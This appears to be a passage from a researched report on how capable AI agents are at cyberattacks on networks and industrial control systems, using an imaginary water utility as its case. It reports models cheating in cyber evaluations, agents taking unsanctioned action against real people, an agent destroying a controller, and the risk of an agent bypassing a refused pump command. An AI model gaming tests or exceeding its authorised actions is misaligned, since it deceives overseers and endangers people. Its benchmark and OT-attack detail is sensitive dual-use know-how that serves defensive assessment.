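Each of the 300 servers ran one service with a publicly known flaw and either one or three services without known flaws. The agents had standard scanning tools and Metasploit, a public collection of ready-made exploits. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, got into 69% of the servers, closely followed by Claude Opus 4.5. The weakest, a Chinese open-weight model from 2024, got into about 11%. Average success was only slightly lower on servers with three services without known flaws (36%) than on those with one (about 39%).

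A server counted as a success if any of three attempts worked, so Gemini's 69% success rate overstates how reliable a single attempt would be. If Gemini succeeded exactly once on each server it got into, its success rate per attempt was 23%. The 300 servers contained just 30 different flaws, each repeated in ten combinations of services, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests.

The test did not require an agent to discover anything new. Gemini exploited one flaw that became public three months after its training data ended, because the collection already held an exploit for it. The model only had to recognise the service and pick the right tool. Published material about older flaws may also have helped. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026), a study of penetration-testing agents, notes that solutions to public practice machines may be in a model's training data, so an agent that solves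 one may be recalling the solution rather than working it out. Luo and colleagues built new combinations of services, so an agent could not have memorised the solution to a whole server, but it could have memorised how to exploit the flaw. Their results matter most to organisations that leave known flaws unpatched.

The Cyber Weapon Index covers more of an intrusion. It averages two scores, one for finding flaws in compiled programs and one for progress through a network that uses Active Directory. In August, Claude Mythos scored 74 and 86, giving an index of 80. When it started with a stolen employee login, it gained domain administrator rights in every attempt. Three other models gained these rights in some attempts, but only Mythos did so without a login. About two thirds of the 18 models reliably gained some initial access from outside.

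As of 28 October, Claude Opus 5 led the 30 models ranked in Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026). It gained full administrative control in every attempt, both with and without a login. Anthropic reports that another of its models, Claude Mythos 5.1, substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all the security tests that it published. The best score by a Chinese model for progress through the network rose from 47 in August to 70 in October. GLM-5.3-Flash, which scored 70, can run on a user's own computers, where its maker cannot monitor or block an attack.

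A perfect record is hard to interpret without the number of attempts, and Booz Allen says in its description of the method only that it repeated each test. With five attempts, a model with a true success rate of 55% would still have a 5% chance of a perfect record. A low score does not necessarily show a lack of ability, because some models refused to attack. The index tests each model without extra software, but Booz Allen found that an attack harness, which supplies tools, memory and feedback, brought a Claude Sonnet model close to Mythos, in agreement with the ARTEMIS result. Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the subject and calls for more American effort on both attack and defence, but it scored the models from network records rather than from their own claims.

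Results on AISI's network, The Last Ones, give the clearest record of change over time. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts. In May, AISI reported that a later version finished in six of ten. The newest results, from July, are in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The two best models finished in six and seven of ten attempts, too small a difference to rank them. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, finished once and completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the public versions would refuse more often.

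An agent's budget also affects how far it gets. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the paper behind the network, covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that performance rose in proportion to the logarithm of the computation spent, with no plateau. In other words, each doubling of the budget bought roughly the same amount of extra progress. A run at AISI's usual limit cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, which completed half the steps on average. With DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model, it cost $1.19, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

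Some of this progress may not reflect skill at intrusion. In July, AISI (2026) reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### What a defended company adds

These tests show that an agent can take over a small, poorly defended network once it has some access. Many real organisations have networks like this, quite possibly including the utility. But in the tests, nobody noticed the intruder and locked its account or disconnected its machine. The Last Ones was also deliberately built with a path to the end, and agents are not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that it could not be sure whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

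Even occasional detection could greatly change the results. Suppose each of 32 steps carried an independent 5% chance that defenders would notice and shut the intruder out. An agent that otherwise always succeeded would then finish only 0.95³², or 19%, of its attempts. If the chance of detection were 2% per step, it would finish 52%. But an attacker who tried twenty similar companies, with an independent 19% chance at each, would have about a 99% chance of taking over at least one.

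Agents have improved less at avoiding detection than at attacking. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular with OpenAI, reports that the model succeeded in 100% of attempts at simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its success rate on evasion tasks was 52%, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The suite has only 22 tasks across three subjects, so the evasion result is based on few tasks. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

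Laboratory tests can understate the danger too. They usually leave an agent to work alone within a fixed budget, while a real attacker can spend more, try again after a failure and step in when the agent gets stuck. The utility can commission a test of its own network, with its defenders responding as they normally would, since it cannot work out its own risk from a success rate in a simulation.

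### When an authorised test does damage

An authorized security test can still disrupt the systems it is meant to protect. Lin and colleagues warn that a large network scan can slow or stop a service, as a deliberate flood of traffic would. They also classed account lockouts as unsafe. Testing a database can change or delete records, and a successful exploit can expose private data. An agent with several sub-agents can cause such problems quickly, because one sub-agent may scan a server while another tries to log in to it.

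The utility might accept a slow billing website in order to find a serious flaw, but it would not accept losing its customer database. Its rules of engagement should therefore limit how fast an agent may scan, list the actions that need a person's approval and name someone who can stop the test at any hour. Under the university's rules, professionals could restart a machine if an exploit required it, but had to contact the university if a service did not come back. An agent needs an equally clear instruction, and someone must be available to receive its message whenever it is running.

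Testing a copy avoids much of this risk. AISI spent two weeks using AI models to search a staging version of its research platform for bad settings, and found and fixed several real problems. However, a copy may lack the forgotten accounts and old files that an intruder would use to enter the live network. Testing a copy also protects other systems only if the agent cannot reach them. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine test in July 2026 in which agents with open internet access took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

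## Agents and industrial equipment

When a careless test damages records on an office network, the owner can usually restore them from a backup. A backup can't repair a burned-out pump or undo a flooded street, so a test that a water utility would readily allow in its office may be too dangerous for its plant.

### How a failed attack can stop a process

The programmable logic controller (PLC) at a pump station repeats a cycle many times a second. It reads its sensors, runs its program and switches the pump on or off. In many models, the same processor also handles network traffic, and it may fall behind if a scanner sends thousands of requests. Many PLCs have a timer that halts the program when a cycle takes too long, because a controller acting on old readings is unsafe. The pump may then stop even though the scanner found no flaw and nobody broke in.

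A single unexpected message can also crash an old device. Sabin (2026) warns in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* that even an unsuccessful attack could therefore disrupt essential operations. When the security company Forescout had the language model Claude attack a programmable logic controller (PLC) in a laboratory, the attempts repeatedly crashed the controller before Claude had a working exploit. The researchers could restart the device and try again, but at a pump station each crash would have interrupted the control loop.

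Many industrial protocols also let devices carry out commands without checking who sent them. Modbus, which dates from the late 1970s, is still a de facto standard for industrial devices. A basic Modbus command names a device, an action and a value, and has no place for a password or signature. Engineers could accept this when isolation was a plant's main defence, as Booz Allen's *Critical Infrastructure Under Attack* (2026) describes. A proprietary variant called UMAS originally had no authentication or encryption either, according to *PLC vulnerabilities can enable deep lateral movement inside OT networks*. Its maker added protection in stages, but Forescout's researchers found that UMAS was still not completely safe.

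An intruder on such a network may not need an exploit, because devices carry out valid commands whoever sends them. They will also carry out a command that an authorised agent sends to the wrong address.

Secrecy matters less in a plant than in an office. The water level in a tower rarely needs to be kept secret, but a false reading could make the tower overflow. Disconnecting a suspicious computer is a standard defensive measure that IT staff can take at once in an office, but if they disconnect a plant's SCADA server, the pumps keep running and the operators can no longer monitor them.

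### Three different abilities

A claim that AI can "hack a water plant" may refer to any of three abilities:

| Ability | Example at the utility | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the control network | Connecting from the office to the SCADA server | The gateway, with its firewalls and login checks |
| Commanding a device | Making a PLC start a pump | A password, or a switch that allows only local control |
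| Causing a chosen physical effect | Making a water tower overflow | A float switch that cuts the pump's power, or an alert operator |

Suppose the tower holds 1,000 cubic metres and is 80% full, and the pump delivers 150 cubic metres an hour more than the town uses. The tower will overflow after

200 / 150 = 1.33 hours, or 80 minutes.

An intruder who can start the pump must keep it running for all that time without an operator noticing. If a float switch is wired directly to the pump's power supply, no message to the PLC can override it. Some plants rely instead on programmable safety controllers, which an intruder may be able to reach over a network.

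Intruders can do harm without this much control. Cybersecurity Dive reports that in the summer of 2026, hackers with suspected links to Iran targeted water and wastewater utilities in 12 American states. They changed passwords and temporarily left operators unable to monitor their systems. Some operators had to suspend water service briefly or deal with sewage floods. The hackers probably did not choose where the sewage would go, but an attacker who wants to destroy a particular machine needs much more precise control over the outcome.

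### Reaching the control network

Booz Allen, the contractor behind the Cyber Weapon Index, published a test of AI models against industrial equipment in October 2026. It has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells OT security services and has carried out more than 500 assessments, according to its *OT Cybersecurity for Business*. Its laboratory in Virginia imitates a factory, with hundreds of IT and OT devices in layered zones. These include real controllers, a SCADA system, a motor drive and a robot arm.

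*Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which AI models met all eight objectives for attacking operational technology (OT). The models received the network boundaries but no code, engineering documents or guidance about OT. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes.

That time is for a single run, and *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) likewise measures it from the point when the model had already compromised the perimeter. An attacker might need much longer to get that far. The score of eight out of eight counts objectives, so it does not measure how often attempts failed.

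Still, 16 minutes leaves defenders very little time. If the utility's one security specialist checked alerts once an hour, the chance of a check falling within a given 16-minute period would be 16/60, or 27%. Firewalls, network divisions and security software slowed the models or flagged unusual activity, but the models often found another route. Experience with human intruders suggests that such barriers are worthwhile anyway. SANS, a security training organisation, notes that attackers moved quickly from entry to impact in networks with few internal barriers. In better-divided networks, the same intrusions were slower and easier to notice.

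AISI also has a simulated industrial range called Cooling Tower, in which an attack takes seven steps. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that the most recent models it tested, released up to February 2026, completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and none completed more than three. Claude Mythos Preview also failed to finish the attack in April, but AISI cautioned that this did not show the model to be bad at attacking operational technology, because it had got stuck in the ordinary IT parts of the range.

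A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete Cooling Tower. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). With only ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is wide, from about 7% to 65%.

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, simulates a corporate network, so it does not test skill with industrial equipment, but it is relevant to the obstacle that stopped Mythos Preview in April. The network has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted route for an attacker. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), both OpenAI models in the title succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

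GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The conditions favoured GPT-6.2 Astra because AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave it a head start. Even so, a plant that relies on its office network to keep intruders away from the gateway has less protection than AISI's April results suggested.

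### Commanding a device

In Booz Allen's SCADA test, a model found a gateway with live, authenticated connections to fourteen OT devices, including every programmable controller it had identified. An intruder who controlled the gateway would therefore have access to all fourteen. The model wrote that it could send them real commands and "make the operator screens lie" at the same time. At the imaginary utility, false screens could hide a rising water level for the 80 minutes the tower takes to overflow.

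Any SCADA server needs connections like these to work, so the utility cannot remove them. It has to restrict who can use the server instead, and it should not let an office agent's account log in merely for convenience.

The model's first attempt to change the operators' displays failed because it had edited the wrong version of the interface. It detected that nothing had changed, found the right version and covered the control-room screens with its own display. A fixed script would have stopped at the first failure or wrongly reported success.

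One controller initially rejected a stop command, and in one run a local setting blocked a remote motor start. Protections of this kind can be cheap. For example, some PLCs have a key switch on the front that prevents anyone from changing the program over the network. The models mostly relied on default passwords and the devices' own protocols, so changing the passwords would also have removed some of their easiest ways in.

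Forescout, which sells security products for industrial networks, tested a more difficult method in an experiment published in late summer 2026. Its researchers wanted to take over a PLC made by the German company WAGO without a password, using a known flaw in the controller's software. They already had an exploit for a similar WAGO model and asked Claude to adapt it. Claude had a compiled copy of the software and could test its work on a real device, but it had no source code or debugger (a tool for watching a program's memory as it runs).

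Claude Sonnet 4.6 crashed the controller but could not take it over. The researchers switched to Claude Opus 4.6, which could keep track of more of the work at once, and told it to ask for help when uncertain. A researcher then showed it where the flaw was and helped it reconstruct parts of the program. The session that produced a working exploit lasted 8 hours 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in model charges. These figures cover only the final stage, and the cost excludes the researcher's time.

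Progress was much faster after that, and within 12 minutes Claude had produced two small programs that ran on the controller. They sent harmless network messages and did not operate any machinery. The researchers then asked Claude to help turn the exploit into a tool for remote control. In the process, one of Claude's tests wrote to the wrong part of the controller's permanent memory and destroyed the device.

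Forescout concedes that the same researcher could arguably have adapted the exploit without AI in less time, at lower cost and without damaging the controller. Daniel dos Santos, its vice president of research, told Cybersecurity Dive that the AI had needed help with both what to exploit and how. The experiment therefore tested a specialist working with an assistant and provides little evidence of what a beginner could do.

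The evidence also comes from early-2026 models, and later models have gone much further on The Last Ones. The cost may also be less of an obstacle than it seems, because an exploit can be reused on identical equipment. If all twelve of the utility's pump stations had the same controller and software, the $536 would come to about $45 per station.

Forescout considers an authorised agent that takes a wrong action on a physical system a more immediate risk than an agent that decides by itself to attack one. Its own loss of a controller supports this view. Claude destroyed the controller while doing what the researchers had asked, and nobody had planted instructions for it to follow.

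### Causing a chosen physical effect

In Booz Allen's final test, a model located the robot arm, gained administrative control of it and worked out how to move it. The model moved the arm after a person approved, as the rules required for any physical action. This is good evidence that a model can get as far as moving machinery, but Pogorelec describes no guard or safety controller that the model had to defeat first.

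In the same tests, a model came closer to a safety system when it noticed a protective relay, which trips circuit breakers when it senses an electrical fault. The relay kept sending requests to another device that never answered. The model identified the relay as critical to safety and worked out how an intruder could pose as the other device, which might let the intruder control the relay under the right conditions. If a relay were disabled, a fault could damage equipment or start a fire. But the model had found only a possible way to control the relay, which is well short of making it fail at a chosen moment.

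Frenos tested this kind of planning on a larger scale. The company sells simulated penetration tests of OT, according to CIO Influence's *Frenos Launches Industry’s First IT/OT Cybersecurity Intelligence Catalog*. In October 2026 it published nearly 17,000 tests of ten AI models. In 2,520 of them, a model received information about a target and had to produce a complete plan to achieve a set objective. The models did not carry out the plans.

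Sabin reports that three models produced successful plans in about 90% of attempts. Three that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9%. The best foreign open-weight model reached 36.2%, and the best American one 5.2%. If Frenos divided the attempts equally, each model made 252, so chance cannot explain gaps this large. Some low scores may reflect refusals rather than a lack of skill, as happened on Booz Allen's index. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests or tell which products can produce successful plans.

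The software around the models was fairly simple, and the company's technology chief, Harry Thomas, expects better software could have given them a larger advantage. His view fits the results from ARTEMIS and the Cyber Weapon Index.

A plan can look correct and still fail in a real plant. An agent might plan to overflow the utility's tower without knowing about the float switch, because the switch is not connected to the network and appears in no inventory. It might rely on a drawing that still shows a valve engineers removed years ago. An intruder's agent could discover some of these mistakes only by trying the plan, and a failed attempt might alert the operators.

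Nevertheless, much of the work between gaining access and causing a chosen effect is planning. An attacker has to know which sensor sends data to which controller, what the controller operates and how the process will respond. According to SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*, the industrial security company Dragos found that attackers were mapping such control loops in 2025, whereas previously they had broken into networks and waited. Attacks with physical consequences are still rare. Waterfall Security Solutions, another vendor, counted 57 worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*.

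In earlier research, human researchers at Forescout worked out how an attacker could override the safety system on a movable bridge, which took substantial expertise and effort. Agents faced no comparable test with Booz Allen's robot arm or the WAGO controller, and Frenos's models only wrote plans. The evidence that agents can reach and command industrial equipment is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they can defeat the protections around a dangerous process.

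### Whether general models add anything specific to OT

Sceptics can point out that the most successful attacks on plants have been simple. The Iranian-affiliated group that disrupted American PLCs in 2026 got in through exposed controllers. Booz Allen's models mostly used default passwords and ordinary protocols, as a skilled engineer could have done. Dragos found no novel exploit by the AI that an intruder used against Mexican government organisations. When Forescout tried something more sophisticated, the AI may have made the job slower and more expensive. Mythos Preview's failure in April suggests that getting through the office network can be the difficult part of attacking a plant. On this view, better models make intruders better at attacking IT networks, and utilities need the same defences as before.

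Those on the other side of the argument are more concerned with who can carry out an attack. Alspach (2026) writes in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* that hackers have often been discouraged by the expertise and effort that specialised industrial systems require. Security experts told Alspach that AI is dramatically lowering this barrier. Booz Allen's models had no OT guidance, yet one recognised what a protective relay was for and why it mattered. In a single run, a model combined research, exploit writing and troubleshooting that used to take several specialists days.

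An agent from the Spanish company Alias Robotics completed 32 of 34 challenges in a 2025 contest organised by Dragos, which is further evidence that AI can handle industrial material. But the agent used the company's own specialised model, so the result is weaker evidence about general models. Contest puzzles also do not have a running process that the agent could disrupt.

These positions are compatible, because AI could let many more people use existing methods of attack without adding new ones. That would matter a great deal to the utility, because attackers seldom had reason to spend weeks of a specialist's time on a town of 60,000 people, but they might target it if an agent could do the work in an afternoon. Expert groups that already know how to attack a plant would gain less, mainly speed and the ability to work on many targets at once.

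Tests of models on their own cannot show how much AI helps a person. A better experiment would recruit people with IT skills but no OT experience, give half of them an AI agent, and have everyone attack the same test plant. If the group with agents commanded more devices, that would be direct evidence that AI replaces scarce expertise. Repeating the experiment with OT specialists would show whether AI helps them too.

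Forescout advises owners not to dismiss a flaw in a controller just because it seems hard to exploit. This is sensible even if the sceptics are right about today's attacks, because an exploit that takes a specialist and $536 this year will probably take less expertise and money long before a utility replaces its PLCs.

### Emulating attacks to test a plant's defences

Defenders can use the same abilities for adversary emulation, reproducing a known attacker's methods to see whether their defences would stop or detect them. In the summer of 2025, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, tried this with Claude Sonnet 4 on a realistic model of a water treatment plant. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes the project.

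PNNL's researchers built software that let them describe an attack in ordinary language. Claude turned the description into a series of actions and carried them out, partly with tools the researchers had already written. PNNL estimates that reconstructing an attack took three hours instead of several weeks, but it did not time two teams to compare. Anthropic sells Claude and so has a commercial interest in the result. The work also depended on experts who had built the tools and understood the plant.

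The gain in speed is useful mainly because defenders need to run an emulation more than once. The utility might discover that nobody notices an intruder moving from the gateway to the SCADA server, and add an alarm. It then has to repeat the attack to find out whether the alarm works. It may never do so if each emulation takes three weeks, but if each takes three hours, it can test the alarm the same day and try several variations of the attack by the end of the week.

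During one run, a tool for bypassing a Windows security feature failed, and Claude switched to another known technique. This is useful in an emulation, because a real attacker would probably do the same, but it could be dangerous in a working plant. A technician repairing a pump may set it to local control so that nobody can start it remotely. If an agent tries to start the pump and the command is refused, it may treat the refusal as another defence to bypass. If it succeeds, the technician could be injured.

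This is a strong reason to run emulations on a model of the plant, where a person can also approve each physical action, as in Booz Allen's laboratory. Plant owners already take similar care with repairs. Booz Allen's *Build a Holistic OT Cybersecurity Strategy in 4 Steps* recommends testing software and hardware in a laboratory to make sure a patch does not break anything. A utility of this size could hardly afford a full copy of its plant. PNNL runs its model plant for CISA, and shared facilities like it could serve many small utilities with similar equipment.

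Automated defence of a live plant is harder because the defender's own actions can interrupt the process. *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an intrusion-response agent trained on 14 days of network traffic. The agent uses six packet counts, which measure traffic volume, to decide whether to reboot a live process. These counts do not directly measure tank levels or pipe pressure, so they could be the same when a restart would be harmless and when it would cut off the water during a fire.

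Forescout suggests that owners decide in advance which responses to delegate to such systems, and consider whether each one can be reversed. The utility could let an agent block a suspicious connection from the office, since an operator can restore it within minutes. The case for letting an agent restart the controller that doses the water with chlorine is weaker, because operators cannot recall water that has already left the plant.

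## From finding to repair

Learning about a flaw does not make a utility safer until someone repairs the flaw or puts it out of an attacker's reach. Usually the software's maker writes a fix, and the owner of each affected machine tests and installs it. Agents can help with every step, but they need more dangerous access rights as the repair gets closer to live equipment.

### One finding, eight steps

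Suppose an agent discovers the mistake in the login page of the utility's remote-access server, which could let a stranger into the gateway without a password. The maker has to write the fix, and the utility can do the rest:

| Step | What an agent can do | Rights it needs | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Describe the flaw and how to reproduce it | Sending reports | Staff spend hours on a flaw that does not exist |
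| Check | Reproduce the flaw on a copy of the server | Control of a test machine | A real flaw drops out, or a false one goes forward |
| Ranking | Compare the flaw with the inventory and firewall rules | Reading network records | An urgent repair waits |
| Ticket | Open a repair job and assign it | Writing to the ticket system | The wrong team gets the job, or two teams do |
| Fix | Write a change to the code | Proposing changes to the maker's code | The flaw remains, or a new one appears |
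| Test | Install the update on a copy and run normal tasks | Control of a test copy | A faulty update reaches the gateway |
| Installation | Install the update and restart the server | Administrator rights on the live server | Engineers lose remote access to the plant |
| Confirmation | Try the original attack again | Permission to test the live server | The utility closes the job while the flaw is still open |

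An agent that ranks findings only needs to read records, so its worst mistake is usually to delay a repair. An agent that installs updates can cause an outage even if the update is good, for example by restarting a server while an engineer is using it to correct a chlorine dose. The utility can limit the damage by giving the two agents separate accounts, so that the ranking agent cannot restart anything.

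The ticket system is also a target because it may list every unrepaired flaw with instructions for reproducing it. An intruder who steals the account of an agent that reads all the tickets gets the whole list. In its public ledger of findings, Anthropic at first publishes only a hash of each one, a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal the record's contents but lets outsiders check later that nobody altered it. The utility's staff need more detail than a hash, but a technician installing an update only needs to know the machine, the update and the deadline, so the utility can keep the reproduction steps in a separate store that few accounts can open.

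### Checking reports

Agents can do much of the checking themselves. Forescout used a set of agents called RAPTOR to search OpenNDS, free software that runs login pages for public Wi-Fi. RAPTOR raised 72 alerts and then discarded 66 of them as false. Another agent tried to trigger the remaining six on a running copy and discarded four more. The last two were real flaws that nobody had reported. Without this filtering, someone would have had to read all 72 alerts to find them. But no person looked at the 66 discarded alerts, so any real flaw among them was missed.

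Human reviewers have been unable to keep up with Anthropic's search for vulnerabilities in open-source software. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduces a service that sends findings, without human review, straight to projects that ask for them. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, the service suits projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

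On 5 November, the data-transfer project curl received 45 vulnerability reports at once. Its maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, according to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026). They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs at all. The remaining report proposed a fix that would have created the vulnerability it described.

91% of the reports identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. curl had recently raised its bar for low-severity vulnerabilities, which lowered the second figure. Stenberg considers the reports high in quality but thinks they present far too many bugs as vulnerabilities. Thirteen days after the reports arrived, eleven of the bugs were still unfixed.

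### Strain on maintainers and bug bounties

In September 2025, curl's seven-member security team received three or four reports a week and usually sent a first reply within an hour (Stenberg, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, 2025). For several days in October 2026, it received about ten a day. Sorting them took most of Stenberg's working week (Stenberg, *Daniel's week*, 2026).

Payment is not the main reason for the rise in vulnerability reports. curl closed its bug bounty in January 2026, yet nine months later it was receiving far more reports. In April, HackerOne, the largest bounty platform, suspended new submissions to its Internet Bug Bounty. CERT-EU reports that AI-generated submissions, some genuine and some poor, had overwhelmed the people who check and repair flaws in open-source software.

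Maintainers cannot simply ignore minor reports. If curl refuses to issue a CVE, the public catalogue number for a vulnerability, the reporter can appeal and another body may issue it. Since 26 October, curl has required people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so that more volunteers can help assess and fix them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit them. Curl still handles serious flaws in private.

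A severity rating that is too high also makes work for the software's users. Górny (2026) writes in *The next circle of security hell* that a flaw may have a CVE with an absurdly high score before the maintainers have judged it. Security scanners then raise alarms until someone installs a fix. The utility's one specialist could spend a morning on such an alarm while the login mistake remains unfixed.

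### Fixes written by agents

The strongest evidence that agents can write good fixes comes from OpenSSL. AISLE found 20 of the vulnerabilities that OpenSSL published in three releases, and the official fixes for ten of them came from its system. According to AISLE, OpenSSL's maintainers still had to check the findings, refine the patches, and coordinate releases across several versions of the library and with the distributors who package it.

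OpenSSL also uses AISLE's agent to examine proposed changes before merging them. A maintainer mentions the agent in a comment, and it investigates the code and suggests a fix. AISLE reports that the team then discusses the suggestion before using it. The agent only has to read code and post comments, so a bad suggestion takes some of the team's time but doesn't change the code.

CERT-EU's testing agents have more permissions. For each confirmed flaw, they write a patch on a separate branch of the code and can open a merge request, a formal proposal to add the patch to the main version. A reviewer can still reject the request. CERT-EU warns that models' patches sometimes introduce new problems.

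curl's experience was less encouraging than OpenSSL's. A few of the patches that came with the 45 reports were almost exactly right, but more often the maintainers had to work through a long report and write the fix themselves. AISLE was describing its own successes, whereas Stenberg described a whole batch, so an ordinary project should probably expect results closer to curl's.

A proper test of a fix checks that the flaw is gone and that normal work still succeeds. An agent could "repair" the utility's login page by rejecting every password, which would stop the original attack but also lock out every engineer.

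### How many reported flaws have been fixed

Anthropic's search of open-source software has produced the largest public record of repairs to flaws that AI found. The May figures below come from a copy of Anthropic's dashboard text posted to a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026), and the November figures come from the dashboard.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
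| Patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, but the number waiting for a patch almost tripled. Between the two dates, maintainers patched about 100 flaws a month while Anthropic reported about 650 a month. Some of the waiting reports will never need a patch, because Anthropic sent many without checking them and some are false. Others had arrived only recently.

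At first, maintainers patched a somewhat higher share of serious flaws. By May, they had patched 75 of 530 reported flaws of high or critical severity, or 14%. Anthropic put the average time to patch one at two weeks, but that presumably covers only flaws that already had a patch, so it leaves out the slowest repairs. Several maintainers had told Anthropic they were short of capacity, and some had asked it to slow down.

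VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower number of fixes, 217, and compares it with all 37,966 findings. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, attributes the difference to how each side counts. Maintainers have released fixes for 629 flaws, but Anthropic's ledger marks only 217 of these as fixed. Comparing fixes with all 37,966 findings is also misleading, because maintainers cannot fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. The comparison does show how much work remains if most of the candidates are real.

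Companies can fix flaws faster in their own code. Claude Security, Anthropic's commercial scanner, suggests patches that the user can then work through with Claude, according to Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta*. Customers patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after its launch. Anthropic attributes this speed largely to companies fixing their own code instead of waiting for volunteers. It does not say how many flaws customers found, so the share they patched is unknown.

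Checking findings carefully before reporting them may also help. Cornelißen's own project checked each of the 120 findings it reported to 15 open-source projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. The sample is small and comes from a service with an interest in the result, but it suggests that some of Anthropic's backlog is due to sending reports faster than projects can handle them.

### What a published fix tells attackers

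A patch changes the faulty lines of code, so an attacker can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. Models have made this much faster. Nozomi Networks' *Zero-Days at AI Speed* reports that a restricted model, tested on recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows, produced a first working demonstration in as little as 31 minutes. By comparison, a Windows patch typically takes about seven days to reach 90% of systems.

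Software makers try to release a fix and the details of the flaw together. The curl project moved a release forward by a few weeks, to 14 October 2026, because of one serious flaw. Stenberg (2026) announced the date a week ahead in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* but withheld the details until the fix was available. Even so, curl's maintainers find that researchers use AI tools to check every new set of fixes for related mistakes the maintainers missed, and attackers can do the same.

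Open-source projects often develop fixes in public, which makes secrecy harder to maintain. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can use clues from this public work to build working exploits before the official announcement. Projects also sometimes fix the development version but forget to fix the versions people use. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, says that these missing fixes, once very hard to find, are now very easy to find.

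By convention, researchers publish a flaw's details about 45 days after a patch becomes available. This may be far too soon for a plant. Suppose a utility stops its SCADA server for maintenance every 180 days, and patches appear at random times. Only a quarter of the patches (45/180) will appear within 45 days before the next stop, when the utility can install them before the details are public.

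### Installing a patch in a plant

Offices typically take 30 to 60 days to complete a patch cycle, according to CERT-EU, which recommends patching critical flaws in exposed systems within days. Industrial plants take longer. The vendor may need weeks to acknowledge a flaw, more weeks to prioritize it, and weeks or months to test a fix. The plant's owner then runs its own tests and waits for a planned shutdown. Some sectors also require a safety review or a regulator's approval. Nozomi Networks, which sells security products for plants, says installation in industrial settings takes months, but it bases this on general practice rather than a measured average.

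Each of these delays has a reason. For instance, an update that changes how quickly the SCADA server responds could make operators' screens freeze when many alarms arrive at once, and the utility would rather discover this on a copy of the system than on the live one.

While it waits, the utility can use a virtual patch, a firewall rule that blocks the messages an attacker would need to exploit the flaw. The vulnerable machine keeps running unchanged. An agent could draft such a rule within minutes of an announcement, but a rule that is too broad might also block a legitimate command to start a pump. A simulation of the plant can help staff test both the rule and the eventual patch before either affects real equipment.

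### A backlog of 360 flaws

Suppose the utility's plant receives 40 confirmed findings a month and its engineers can repair 10. After a year the number waiting is

(40 − 10) × 12 = 360.

Clearing them would take three years even if no more arrived. If the utility buys a better agent that doubles the findings but does nothing for repair, the backlog after a year rises to

(80 − 10) × 12 = 840.

The additional flaws were already in the plant before the agent found them. But the ticket system now lists more flaws, which gives an intruder more to steal and makes the urgent repairs harder to pick out.

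Faster discovery can also reduce the number of repairs. Suppose the engineers have 240 hours a month, and that each finding takes two hours to assess and each repair takes 16. Assessing 40 findings a month leaves 160 hours, enough for 10 repairs. Assessing 80 findings leaves 80 hours, enough for five. At the higher rate, the plant makes 60 repairs in a year instead of 120, and the backlog reaches 900 findings.

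Ranking flaws by reachability leaves far fewer open to attack without any extra repairs. Suppose an attacker could reach eight of each month's 40 flaws, or 96 a year. If the engineers work in no particular order, they repair a quarter of these and leave 72 open. If they repair the reachable ones first, they fix all eight each month, plus two others. The backlog is still 360 flaws, but an attacker can reach none of them.

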